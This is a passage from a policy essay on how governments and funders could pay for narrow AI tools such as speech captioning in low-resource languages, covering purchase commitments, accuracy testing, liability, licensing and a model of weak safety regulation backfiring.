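If the chance of success is 80 percent, the buyer offers $600,000. If the chance is below 50 percent, the payment would exceed users' total gain, so the buyer should choose an easier target or wait.

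Kremer and colleagues advise vaccine buyers to risk offering too much rather than too little. In one of their calculations, offering $3.50 a dose was better than offering $2 even if there was only a 4 percent chance that manufacturers would refuse the lower price. The case for a higher offer is weaker for captions because the benefit is only one and a half times the payment. Raising the offer from $600,000 to $650,000 makes sense only if there is more than about a 17 percent chance that the company would refuse the lower amount.

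Buyers should design the accuracy test as carefully as they set the price. Muchai and colleagues added 38 hours of farming speech to the training data of a Kikuyu model. Its character error rate fell from 33 to 21 percent on recordings from the same collection, but rose from 32 to 56 percent on farming speech from a different source. A supplier could therefore pass a test that uses recordings from the same collection as its training data, even if the tool works poorly for users. The buyer should have a third party record ordinary conversation, keep the recordings secret until the test, and set a maximum character error rate of, say, 10 percent.

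The buyer could also pay half when the tool passes its test and the other half at $20 per active user. This protects the buyer from paying the full amount for a tool that passes but nobody wants, though it gives the supplier a reason to create fake accounts. Charging each user a small fee would make that expensive. For vaccines, countries' own contributions towards the price can similarly help check that buyers want the product.

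A general model might meet the target first. Muchai and colleagues adapted three models to six African languages, and Phi-4, a general model that originally supported speech in only eight languages, was the most accurate in four of the six. Even without further training, a general model may come close. Keren and colleagues tested a version of Meta's speech model on languages it had not been trained on, giving it ten example recordings at a time. Its character error rate averaged 14.4 percent across 32 of these languages.

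If the contract lapses when a general model overtakes the tool, the company will want more money at the start. A 25 percent chance of being overtaken lowers its chance of payment from 80 to 60 percent and raises the smallest guarantee it would accept to $767,000. Above a 37.5 percent chance, the company would need a guarantee too large to be worthwhile. If the contract instead pays the company regardless, the buyer can overpay. For example, if a free general model leaves the tool worth only $8 more per user, the buyer spends $600,000 on a benefit of $120,000.

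It seems best for the buyer to pay whoever delivers the captions, whatever kind of model they use, and to require a working app, support in the language and five years of service. This would prevent a general model's developer from collecting $600,000 for a lucky test score. A local firm could rent the general model and provide the app, support and service itself, probably for much less than $400,000, so the buyer should let the offer fall over time. The buyer could also pay for the recordings separately and publish them, since they stay useful whichever model is used.

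### Purchasing rules and mandates

Governments can also support narrow tools by buying them for their own use, but their record with technology is discouraging. The Center for Global Development, a research institute, lists failed deployments, inexperienced vendors and contracts that lock the buyer in. It adds that AI products need new kinds of evaluation and go out of date quickly. The institute is working on procurement tools for governments in poorer countries.

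Vaccine buyers had decades to prepare before the pneumococcal commitment. According to PATH's *Vaccine market-shaping 1980-2010*, which looks for lessons for digital products, the WHO set up a programme to approve vaccines for purchase in the 1980s, and a global system of joint purchasing followed in the late 1990s. AI has no established counterpart to the approval programme, so a small health ministry that wants an AI tool to read scans must judge the evidence itself or trust the seller.

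Some researchers want public bodies to prefer narrow tools, as the policing study recommends wherever one is viable. Sellers could meet such a rule by giving a general model an interface that offers only one function. A rule about what the product does would be harder to evade. For example, a police force could require a fixed set of possible outputs, published error rates on local cases, and notice before the supplier changes the underlying model.

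A legal mandate makes companies, rather than the government, buy the tool, as captioning laws did with small television channels. This costs the government little, but companies may buy the cheapest product that complies. If the law requires captions but sets no accuracy standard, a broadcaster can comply with captions that deaf viewers can't follow.

### Public and charitable money

Several funds already describe their purpose as AI in the public interest. The largest recent one is Current AI, which the French government, charities and companies including Google launched in February 2025 with $400 million. Its goal is $2.5 billion over five years (Kahn 2025, *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*). Martin Tisné, France's envoy for public-interest AI, told Kahn that the bottleneck was data more than computing power. He said the fund would also back smaller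 models for specific uses, partly because developers can deploy them more safely.

Other sums are smaller. Around the same time, donors committed $10 million to include African languages in AI models, according to Devex's *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models*. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation announced 149 grants totaling $75.8 million in December 2025, according to BriefGlance's *Beyond the AI Race* (2025). The average grant was about $509,000, roughly the price of the captioning tool above. Even Current AI's opening $400 million is less than 0.2 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic raised in the first half of 2026. Funders on this scale can't compete with the laboratories, but they could pay for a great many recordings.

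Public-interest AI proposals don't always favour narrow tools. T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026) asks the G7 governments to share a computing cluster as a first step towards joint frontier research, which would mean more general systems. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI Policy Brief* concentrates on generative AI for Europe but includes specialised models for industry, science and public services. *Keep The Future Human* comes closer to a programme for narrow tools, calling for an American "Apollo project" for controllable AI, including software that developers can prove secure.

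Rethink Priorities' *Enabling AI for Good* recommends paying charities to adapt existing frontier models for languages with a moderate amount of data, such as Swahili. For languages with very little data, it recommends collecting speech and text first. This approach fits the evidence from Muchai and colleagues. Under it, some of the money for narrow tools would go to the makers of general models.

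### Making risky systems pay

Subsidies make narrow tools cheaper, while liability and taxes can make dangerous general systems more expensive. Aguirre would apply strict liability to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Victims would not have to prove that a developer was careless, and they could recover full damages from any company responsible. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing an approved agency or auditor that its system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, or that it uses little computing power.

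Licensing would follow the same scale. A system strong in only one of the three properties, such as AlphaFold, would need no permission to train but might need a safety case (a documented argument that it is safe) before release. A system strong in two would need registration, a safety case and independent audits. A system strong in all three would need approval before training. Building something narrower would often be the cheapest way to comply, and officials would not have to choose which tools deserve support.

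Aguirre defines a narrow system as one that its developers designed and trained for a fixed, limited set of tasks. A general model with a one-line instruction to write captions would not meet that definition. Its maker could still argue that it was passive, but whether it was would depend on how easily a customer could connect it to other software.

Liability works poorly for the largest harms because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a laboratory worth $100 billion takes a 1 percent risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the laboratory expects to lose only $1 billion. Aguirre proposes letting courts halt dangerous training and backing the threat of lawsuits with regulation.

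A tax equal to the expected harm would avoid the problem of bankruptcy, but someone would have to estimate the harm. Tax authorities could measure computing power much more easily. However, a tax on computing power would also fall on a large weather model, and developers could move their training to another country.

### When rules for specialists backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how, when one company adapts another's general model for a narrow job, regulating only the adapting company can make the product less safe, even though that company knows how customers will use it.

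In their simplest model, the generalist first raises the technology's safety from zero to β₀ at a cost of β₀². The specialist then raises it to β₁ at a cost of (β₁ − β₀)². The product earns revenue equal to β₁, because customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies share it. With an even split, their profits are

generalist: β₁/2 − β₀²  specialist: β₁/2 − (β₁ − β₀)²

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 and the product reaches 0.5. If the law requires the specialist to bring the product to at least 0.49, the generalist can add nothing, knowing that the specialist will have to add the full 0.49.

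| Legal minimum | Generalist's contribution | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49, specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the generalist, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The loss of safety can be larger than 0.01. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 for the specialist alone lowers final safety to that minimum, so a minimum of 0.38 would reduce it by almost a quarter. A minimum of 0.5 or more can't reduce safety in this way. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum reduces safety whenever the two companies share the revenue, and in their examples the range of harmful minimums widens as the generalist's share grows.

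A law that requires both companies to invest a minimum amount can leave both better off. Each would gain if the other invested more, but without the law, neither can trust the other to keep a promise to do so.

The model reduces safety to one number and assumes that customers reward it, which they may not do when the harm falls on others. It also doesn't apply to a toolmaker that trains its own AI model. Still, a hospital regulator that sets a low standard for companies selling diagnostic assistants, and none for the underlying AI model, could shift the cost of safety onto the smaller firms that a subsidy was meant to help.

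### Correcting harms or choosing technologies

Acemoglu takes a position between leaving innovation to the market and letting officials direct it. Governments have often backed the wrong technologies, and he assumes that companies and scientists are better at experimenting. But a government that can measure a harm or a difference in markups can correct for it without knowing which technology will succeed. To set a carbon tax, for example, it has to estimate climate damage but doesn't have to predict whether batteries will succeed.

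A subsidy for "narrow AI" is a poor instrument because it depends on a system's breadth instead of its effects. It would pay for manipulative companion apps and software that designs poisons, but not for a harmless general model. Liability for damage and payment for captions that deaf people can read both target outcomes directly. Strict rules for the most dangerous systems, however, depend on judgements about catastrophe, even if they are described as corrections to the market.

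Doing nothing is a serious option, because investment in specialised companies has not collapsed, general models keep lowering the cost of new tools, and a programme that takes three years to design may end up subsidising something that phones already do for free. In the captioning example, the tool brings users $180,000 of benefit a year and costs $20,000 a year to run, so the $400,000 spent on development takes two and a half years to pay back, even if success is certain. If a general model will produce good captions in the language within two years, waiting is better.

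Waiting to record speech is harder to defend. Bartley and Ragni note that nearly half of the world's languages are endangered. A better model in 2030 could learn from speech recorded now, but nobody can record a language's fluent speakers after they have died.
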